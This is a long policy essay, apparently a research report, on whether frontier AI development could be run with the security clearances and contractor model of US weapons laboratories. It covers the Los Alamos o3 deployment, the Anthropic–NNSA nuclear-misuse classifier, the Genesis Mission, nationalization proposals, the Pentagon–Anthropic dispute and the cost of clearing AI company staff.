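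Therefore, nobody can calculate what share of thefts the laboratories catch, or say with confidence that they protect secrets better than an uncleared company would. The same uncertainty would apply to model weights, because a government could secretly run a stolen model for years.

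## What do AI companies already do with the weapons laboratories?

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model was then one of the company's most capable. Los Alamos installed it on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer, so the laboratory already has some experience of guarding an AI company's secrets.

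Anthropic has worked with NNSA to spot people who want an AI model's help with nuclear weapons. Both companies also take part in the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for applying AI to science.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the partnership that January. It planned to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and then move Venado to a classified network that Livermore and Sandia could also use. Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing, would also work on the deployment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025).

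Venado was on the classified network by 28 August, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running. The move cut off some unclassified research projects, which is one reason the laboratory ordered two more AI supercomputers, one of them for less sensitive science.

Scientists at the three laboratories type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Los Alamos said they would study subjects including the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing there, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

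Los Alamos holds a copy of o3's weights, but OpenAI presumably still owns them, because it did not train the model under the laboratory's contract. Los Alamos and OpenAI did not say in their announcements who may open the files. The laboratory has very likely limited access to a few cleared administrators.

OpenAI also kept some influence over how the laboratories use its models. It promised a "careful and selective review" of nuclear uses and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. But the company cannot monitor a disconnected network remotely, so any review depends on what the laboratories choose to show those researchers.

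The classified network protects the laboratories' questions and data better than it protects the model. OpenAI was selling access to o3 over the internet in the same year, so other copies were running in commercial data centres. Those copies would probably have been easier for a spy to steal than the one at Los Alamos. The armed delivery makes more sense as practice for delivering a model that exists nowhere else.

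### Anthropic and nuclear misuse

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024 to see whether they would give people dangerous help with nuclear weapons. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic arranged the testing through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

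After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, because it did not want to give the government its users' real ones. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled the artificial conversations correctly.

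In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which implies that nearly three quarters of the examples were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would have had about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

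Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so even a small error rate would make most alarms false, as with polygraph screening. When Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

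Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that if Claude never learned nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair point about secrets, but a model might still help someone combine published physics and engineering. NNSA presumably tested for this, but outsiders cannot settle the question because much of the testing took place in a classified setting.

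The arrangement is still a useful precedent because NNSA did not have to clear Anthropic's whole staff. It reduced what it knew to a list the company could use. This works when the government holds the secret and the company needs only a summary. It would not help protect model weights, because the company holds that secret and its engineers need the weights themselves.

### Suppliers with their own terms

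The laboratories use other commercial models too. Sandia set up a walled-off copy of ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud in 2024 so that staff could ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. Livermore made Claude available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people.

Livermore's access to Claude came into doubt on 27 February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase out the company's products. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), DOE said it was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts.

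Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) noted that the order let Anthropic's models stay on classified networks for six more months, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that the government was threatening both to ban Claude as a danger and to commandeer it as essential.

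OpenAI then agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, the agreement over which Caitlin Kalinowski resigned. The Pentagon had already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, September 2026) described close cooperation between the military and the same four companies, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain.

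A dispute like Anthropic's would be unlikely with a laboratory operator. At Los Alamos, for example, DOE decides what work Triad does, and Triad has no product of its own to withhold. An AI company that licenses a model can attach conditions, and if the government objects, its main remedy is to stop buying. Anthropic was still contributing to the Genesis Mission in October 2026, so DOE evidently had not broken with the company completely.

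### The Genesis Mission

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025, aiming to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, leads it. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project in the executive order that set it up, but most of the programme resembles an ordinary research grant scheme whose company partners are unusually large.

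Press accounts of the Genesis Mission's size have ranged from $320 million in its early months to $5 billion in July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). The larger sum covers several federal agencies. The table gives the main amounts, which overlap because the $5 billion probably includes the smaller federal ones.

| Amount | What it covers | Who provides it |
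|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | The mission as a whole, July 2026 | Several federal agencies |
| $293 million | First funding call for research teams | DOE |
| $159 million | Larger second-phase projects, October 2026 | DOE |
| $96 million | Early-career researchers, October 2026 | DOE |
| $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits, October 2026 | 11 companies |

*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports the October federal awards. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. Credits let researchers use a company's computers or models without paying. They probably cost the company less than their stated value, and they may win it customers.

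Anthropic has a separate multi-year partnership with DOE under the mission. It offers researchers access to Claude and to a team of its engineers, who can build tools such as software that connects Claude to scientific instruments.

According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said the first funding call drew more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times DOE's previous record. DOE chose 278 projects in July, about one proposal in 18. They involve 342 institutions, including 16 national laboratories. Large teams had to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered every other kind of participant, including universities.

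*Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. These subjects are mostly civilian, so the projects probably won't show much about how companies and weapons scientists would share secret work.

In October the Department of Energy added 18 awards, 12 of them for second-phase projects averaging about $13 million each. That brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Gil has said that the Genesis Mission needs more money from Congress and a bipartisan law to survive changes in politics. Without such a law, a new president could drop the programme.

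The source of the money is also disputed. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil rejected accounts of his office diverting other research funds to Genesis. If those accounts are right, some of the mission's growth comes at the expense of the laboratories' other science.

### Training stays with the companies

No company or weapons laboratory has announced training a frontier model at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. A secret project is possible but unlikely, because the companies have the larger computers and most of the people who know how to train such models. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that in AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role".

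The laboratories do train specialised models. Los Alamos National Laboratory used its Venado supercomputer to build one that predicts how materials fracture. Its scientists hope to extend the method to other fields by training on experiments and physics simulations instead of the text and images that companies mostly use. The laboratories also hold data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, which no AI company may see. A weapons laboratory can therefore build models that a company cannot, but these serve narrow scientific purposes and would not replace a general-purpose model.

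In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, Congress gave DOE $150 million to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models". That would pay 50 researchers $3 million each for a year, if none of it were spent on computers.

A company usually trains a model on its own premises, with staff who mostly have no clearance, and gives the government a finished copy or access to one. At Los Alamos, cleared laboratory employees use the model on a government machine under the usual rules for classified work. Those parts of the laboratory system have carried over to AI without much apparent difficulty. The harder parts have not come up, because the developer keeps its own staff, offices and property, and still holds the most valuable new models when a spy would most want them.

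### A shared target for spies

In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz argues that closer cooperation could make both the laboratories and the AI companies more attractive to spies. Wentz is a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that published the piece. He accepts that the weapons systems themselves sit on closed networks, but he worries about the less restricted computers around them, where staff prepare data, run scientific models and share files with partners. A hacker looking for a company's AI secrets there might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

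Wentz also worries that American officials might mistake an attempt to steal commercial AI for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more severely than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but he gives no example, and he concedes that fear of escalation might deter some attackers.

Hackers who cannot get into a laboratory may go after its partners. The administration has proposed an American Science Cloud, which would share laboratory data with universities and companies. Each new member would give attackers another way in. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. The SharePoint attacks of 2025, which reached some of NNSA's unclassified systems, also support his concern about the less protected networks.

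The Venado deployment largely avoids these problems. The weights went into a closed network and commercial copies existed elsewhere, so a thief had little reason to try to steal them from the weapons laboratory. The problems apply more to the Science Cloud, and most to a cleared AI laboratory that trained unreleased models on the same site as warhead design.

Wentz would keep the partnerships. He recommends that the government treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help against hackers. He also wants strict vetting for users of the Science Cloud, with the most sensitive data kept inside the laboratories. A cleared AI laboratory with its own site and networks could reduce the risk further. It could still use the weapons laboratories' methods of vetting and guarding, but its staff would lose easy access to those laboratories' simulations and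 data.

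## Who wants frontier AI run this way, and what do they propose?

Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed a contractor-run, security-cleared AI laboratory. Writers who want the government to run frontier AI usually cite the Manhattan Project or "the national labs", but few mention that contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories. Some want the government to take over whole companies, while others would accept early government access to each new model.

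### Turning the companies into national laboratories

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies only if investors give up on them. Schneier and Sanders think this could happen because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their lead within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give similar models away. The government would then split each company in two. Research and product development would become a public agency "akin to national labs", and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities.

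Despite the comparison, the agency would not be much like Los Alamos. Schneier and Sanders want its models to be open and transparent, so it would have few secrets to protect and little need for clearances. They would also match its pay to the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave, terms the Army largely sought to avoid when it hired a university to run Los Alamos in 1943. The closest existing match is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run.

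*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for nationalizing the companies without waiting for them to fail. Ackerman, a national security journalist, regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men. When some readers took his column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners "should get nothing". He bases his case on sovereignty, so it does not depend on any particular way of running a laboratory.

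Opponents of seizure often object that the staff could quit. In jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), a former engineer at a frontier AI company imagines the government forcing a developer to remove a model's refusals. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month. Investors then worry about political interference, and the company struggles to pay for the computing it has already ordered. The government guarantees those debts in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

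This is a thought experiment, and several of its steps could go differently. The first departures are easy to believe, because many leading researchers are already rich and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The later steps depend on investors panicking.

Schneier and Sanders partly answer this, since they propose acting only after a collapse, when the employees' shares would be worth little and fewer companies would be hiring. Google and Meta would probably still want the best employees. jhallard also concedes that the staff's leverage may not last. A developer that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much easier to control, so on this view the government would gain more by waiting.

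### One government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superintelligence. He argued that no private company could provide the necessary security. He expected the developers to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud computing companies, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He compared the government's relationship with the developers to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Researchers could still have a private employer under such an arrangement, but defence contractors generally own their sites, unlike the contractors that run national laboratories.

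In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. But the measures it proposed were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority for their supplies. The companies would presumably have kept their staff and models. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but the programme his department later launched, the Genesis Mission, also left the developers private.

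*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make the project safer, without saying whether it should exist. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a new model. The weapons laboratories have no safety body with comparable power. Their outside watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can only make recommendations to the energy secretary.

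Hastings-Woodhouse's project would also need a fast way to report danger, and she suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff at Los Alamos were slow to report the missing hard drives despite a strict deadline, so a fast channel would help only if people were willing to use it. That may be why she also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers.

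Some people who fear advanced AI oppose a national project altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025) compare it with three other futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an internationally agreed halt to dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to the models, but the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high, because the United States would be racing to dominate the technology. These ratings, which are their own judgements, support the idea that a single project could keep secrets better, but suggest that secrecy is not the only thing that matters.

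### The nuclear analogy

Much of the appeal of a single project comes from comparing AI to the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can also make decisions that may eventually harm millions of people. But a warhead does damage when someone launches it, whereas an AI model may do harm long after its release, through people its developer has never met. Developers also offer some AI models to the public to use and improve, which no government has done with nuclear weapons.

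Ownership is also different. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that AI's leading researchers, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. General Groves could build Los Alamos from nothing on government land, with the government as its only customer. A successor today would have to take over businesses that already have customers and shareholders. A December 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post made a similar point about the Genesis Mission, describing the American state as a former owner that had become "a mere tenant".

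Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the analogy with nuclear weapons because the same chips run video games and medical imaging. He says he recommends the chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anyone. Nvidia would lose business if governments controlled its chips like uranium.

Supporters of the laboratory model can accept most of this criticism. Their case for clearances and guarded networks requires only that a foreign government badly wants to steal the models, which is true whether or not AI is as dangerous as a bomb. The point about ownership is harder for them to answer, because the laboratories have never had to protect a product that their operator was also selling to the public.

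### A new laboratory beside the companies

The proposal modeled most directly on the national laboratories is also one of the least ambitious. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls on the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, to test AI models, develop standards and advise on export controls. AI companies would keep their model weights. The laboratory would mostly study models that others had trained, because training one on an industrial scale would cost too much. Only some of its staff might need clearances.

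An outside organisation would run the laboratory and employ its staff, so their pay could exceed the civil-service limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the limit that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times or more. That limit is roughly $195,000, which puts new PhDs at about $390,000 and senior researchers at about $975,000 or more. Under its compensation cap for contractors, the government could reimburse all of the new PhD's pay but only about $695,000 of the senior researcher's.

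The budget might be a tighter constraint than the cap. The Federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year, as a guide to the full-sized version. That is about $186,000 per employee for everything, including computers and rent. A laboratory on that budget could afford only a few well-paid AI researchers. The Federation is counting on other attractions, such as the freedom to publish, to draw researchers, and notes that some have left industry for universities on much lower pay.

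Setting up a new FFRDC has recently taken about 18 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear. Commerce would also have to show that no existing organisation could do the work. But the FFRDC rules would help, because a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a laboratory that cannot compete with it. The plan seems quite practical for evaluating AI, but it would do little to protect the weights that stay with the companies.

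### More control, same owners

The government can also tighten its control while the companies stay private, which some writers call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how this might happen in the United States. The government would first require reports and tests, then gain a say over releases, and later have companies develop some models in secret for its own use. The result would probably resemble the defence industry, with private owners, cleared staff and government priority in a crisis. Each company would still own its weights and set its researchers' pay.

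Some of this has begun. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that gives the government 30 days' access to certain models before release. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. According to The Cairo Review, nobody had settled which officials had the authority to decide.

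Another idea is for the government to own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the largest ones, and Trump administration officials have discussed shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly offered 5 percent, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Shares would give the government money and perhaps votes, but a small stake would not let it choose the guards or vet the staff.

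Adam Thierer rejects full and partial government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would choose which companies and technical methods to support, and that competition is better at finding out what works. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

His argument is strongest against a single project, which would have no competitor to expose a bad technical bet. Los Alamos has a rival in Livermore, though two laboratories with one customer are a poor substitute for a market. The argument is much weaker against the Federation's laboratory, which would leave the companies competing. Competition also does not stop spies, and a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government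 help.

The table compares the proposals. Several are vague about employment, which is the part of the laboratory model that matters most for recruitment.

| Proposal | Owner of the weights | Employer | Pay | Contractor-run model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Government | Federal agency | Civil-service scale | Names national laboratories, but not operators |
| Ackerman | Government | Unclear | Unclear | Not part of his argument |
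| Aschenbrenner | Unclear, perhaps a joint venture | Probably private | Unclear | Implied, through defence contractors |
| US-China Commission | Probably the companies | The companies | Set by the companies | Implied, through the Manhattan Project |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Presumably the government | Unclear | Unclear | Implied at most |
| Federation of American Scientists | The companies | An outside operator | Above civil service | Names FFRDCs |
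| The Cairo Review | The companies | The companies | Set by the companies | No, expects something like the defence industry |

### Buying, compelling or seizing

Buying a company is legally the simplest way to take control of it. The government can negotiate for shares or rescue a bankrupt firm, as it did with General Motors in 2009. But Congress would have to provide the money, and investors were talking about trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026. A trillion dollars is about 400 times what Los Alamos was expected to cost each year when Triad won the contract to run it. Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of this expense by waiting for a crash.

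The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president direct scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government could use this power to reserve the best chips for its own project, leaving companies private but unable to train frontier models. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

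It is also unclear whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model. An official can order a thousand ventilators and count them on delivery, but cannot specify a new model's behavior as exactly. The Biden administration used the act more modestly in 2023, to make developers share their safety-test results.

Ackerman calls the Defense Production Act a possible "lever of victory" for seizing AI companies, but the current act does not give the president a general power to take them over. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Taking over an AI company would therefore almost certainly require a new law.

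Even with a new law, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that this protection can cover trade secrets, and model weights would probably qualify. Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would very likely fail in court unless their company was already worthless. The right price would be hard to set because much of an AI company's value depends on models it has not yet built, and paying it would not stop the researchers from resigning.

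### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use these powers against Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and the company could not directly see how the military used the model.

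On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk.

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also set aside the label under one purchasing law. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a broader 2018 law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

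According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The judges thought Anthropic could deny the military some of Claude's functions because it shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, not a supplier's open restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

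On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

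Anthropic's clearance did not settle who decided how the military could use Claude. An operator such as Triad has no comparable veto over military use, so a government that wants control as well as secrecy has a reason to prefer the laboratory model. But there is also some evidence from the dispute that coercion unsettles researchers at other companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

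## Could a frontier AI developer's staff be cleared?

Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance allowed the company to take on classified work, but it did not clear the staff. Each employee who sees classified information also needs a personal clearance. Only US citizens can hold one, and many people who build frontier models are not citizens.

### Headcount and citizenship

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley 2026, citing the Financial Times), which would still be fewer than Livermore has. Google and Meta are far larger companies, so their total headcounts are little help in estimating how many of their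 staff work on AI models.

No developer publishes how many of its staff are citizens, and the available estimates measure slightly different things. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Roughly 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley are foreign-born, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Both figures include immigrants who have become citizens and could apply for a clearance.

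Degree records come closer to measuring citizenship. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the end of the Biden administration, found that non-citizens earned nearly half of American PhDs in AI-related fields, and Lawfare puts their share above half. But some graduates leave the country and others later naturalise.

Visa records give a minimum for the share of staff who are not citizens. EIG, a Washington think tank, estimated that holders of the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce, based on the share of approved applications that employers must file before sponsoring an H-1B worker. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. That is about 4 percent of the company's current staff, though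 some of the 219 may have left. Neither count includes permanent residents or people on other visas.

| Source | Group | Estimate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, cited by Just Security | Leading AI researchers in the US, 2023 | About 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | Includes US citizens |
| Lawfare | College-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley | About 70% foreign-born | Includes US citizens |
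| White House | New US PhDs in AI-related fields | Nearly half non-citizens | Counts graduates instead of employees |
| EIG | US AI workforce | 4.3% on H-1B visas | Leaves out most other non-citizens |
| Rahman | Anthropic | 219 H-1B approvals in six years | Covers one visa type |

Non-citizens may therefore make up 30 percent of a company's whole staff, which is a reasonable guess but an uncertain one. A company of 5,000 would reach that share if half of its 1,500 researchers and about a fifth of its other staff were not citizens.

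### Clearing a company of 5,000

If the government decided to clear everyone at that company, the 1,500 non-citizens could not apply, which would leave 3,500 people. If each waited six months, about as long as DOE contractors did in 2025, the company would lose 1,750 staff-years.

Anthropic's pay bill averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). At that rate, 21,000 staff-months would cost about $2.2 billion. This is an upper limit, because people could do unclassified work while they waited. The government could also let them continue their normal work and classify it only once most of them had clearances. The company would then lose very little time, but uncleared staff would have access to its secrets for another six months.

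Excluding the non-citizens from classified work would eventually lose more staff time than the wait for clearances. Each employee waits only once, but excluding 1,500 people would lose 1,500 staff-years every year, which would exceed the total lost to the wait after 14 months.

The two assumptions that matter most are the length of the wait and the share of non-citizens. The table shows the effect of changing each in turn, and then of cutting the group to 300 people. It assumes that all the group's work is classified from the first day and that people who are excluded or waiting for clearance do no useful work.

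| Case | Non-citizens excluded | Citizens to clear | Wait | Staff-years spent waiting | Total staff-years lost in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 30% non-citizens | 1,500 | 3,500 | 6 months | 1,750 | 3,250 |
| Shorter wait | 1,500 | 3,500 | 3 months | 875 | 2,375 |
| Longer wait | 1,500 | 3,500 | 12 months | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| 15% non-citizens | 750 | 4,250 | 6 months | 2,125 | 2,875 |
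| 45% non-citizens | 2,250 | 2,750 | 6 months | 1,375 | 3,625 |
| 300 staff, 30% non-citizens | 90 | 210 | 6 months | 105 | 195 |
| 300 staff, 50% non-citizens | 150 | 150 | 6 months | 75 | 225 |

A three-month wait is possible now that investigations are faster, but 3,500 applications arriving together might slow them down again. That number equals more than a third of the first-time Top Secret-level decisions DOE made on contractors in 2025. Recruits to the weapons laboratories would be in the same queue.

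The company would also keep hiring. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's study of its own workforce. That growth implies about 3,500 recruits in the year. If 70 percent were citizens and each waited six months for a clearance, around 1,200 people would be waiting at any time.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A company that tripled its staff in a year through steady hiring would have the same median even if nobody left, so the figure doesn't necessarily indicate rapid turnover. A six-month wait for clearance is therefore easier to justify than the median suggests, because many of these recruits may stay for years.

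### Clearing a few hundred people

Clearing only 300 people would cut the time spent waiting by about 94 percent. Whether 300 is enough depends on which secrets the government wants to protect.

Clearing part of the staff might be enough to protect the model weights, if only the engineers who run the machines that store them, some security staff and a few managers could copy them.

The key algorithms are harder to confine to a small group because the people who invent them have to know them. They include training methods that a researcher can remember and explain to a new employer. If 1,000 researchers needed access and half were not citizens, the company would lose 500 of them from that work. It could increase the output of the remaining 500 by giving them more AI agents. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's staff directed were working six times as many hours as the staff, according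 to Wallstreetcn. But agents used for the restricted work would need access to the same secrets and would have to run inside the secure network.

Some researchers would refuse to work in secret, and nobody has good evidence of how many.

### Routes for non-citizens

Defence contractors can request limited access to classified information for a foreign citizen, normally up to the Secret level, under conditions about as narrow as DOE's. An Indian engineer, for example, could handle the best model's weights only if the US government were willing to share them with India, which is unlikely. The engineer might get access to a less sensitive part of the training software.

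Faster naturalisation would remove the citizenship problem. An immigrant normally needs five years as a permanent resident before applying, and people born in China or India often wait years for permanent residence because the law limits each country's share. One provision lets the government waive the five years for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security, but only for five people a year, a limit Congress could raise. A new citizen would still have to pass the background investigation, and close family in China would be a serious concern.

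Immigration policy has mostly moved the other way. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that restrictive policies could make recruiting harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The administration had introduced a $100,000 fee for some H-1B petitions, which the courts have blocked for now, and has proposed another of $103,265. Anthropic also warned that officials might target its employees' visas because of the company's political positions.

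Non-citizens could instead work on the open side of a cleared AI laboratory, as foreign postdocs do at Livermore. They could build consumer products, study older models or do research that the company intended to publish. This would be fairly easy to arrange if the secret group were small, but if most of the interesting research were secret, the open side would be a poor place for an ambitious researcher. The laboratory would also need its own site, because Chinese citizens may not enter the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories.

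Export controls can bar foreign staff even from unclassified work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred any "foreign person", including those in the United States, from access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to cut off its foreign staff until the department lifted the order on 30 June. The export rules are looser than the clearance rules because they generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

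Allied clearances would help a smaller group, which would not include Chinese citizens. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand vet their own citizens, and the United States accepts many of those clearances when it shares secrets with them. But a British researcher who has lived in San Francisco for ten years may not have a British clearance and might struggle to get one from abroad. The two governments would also need to agree to share the AI secrets in question.

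### Foreign-born scientists on the wartime project

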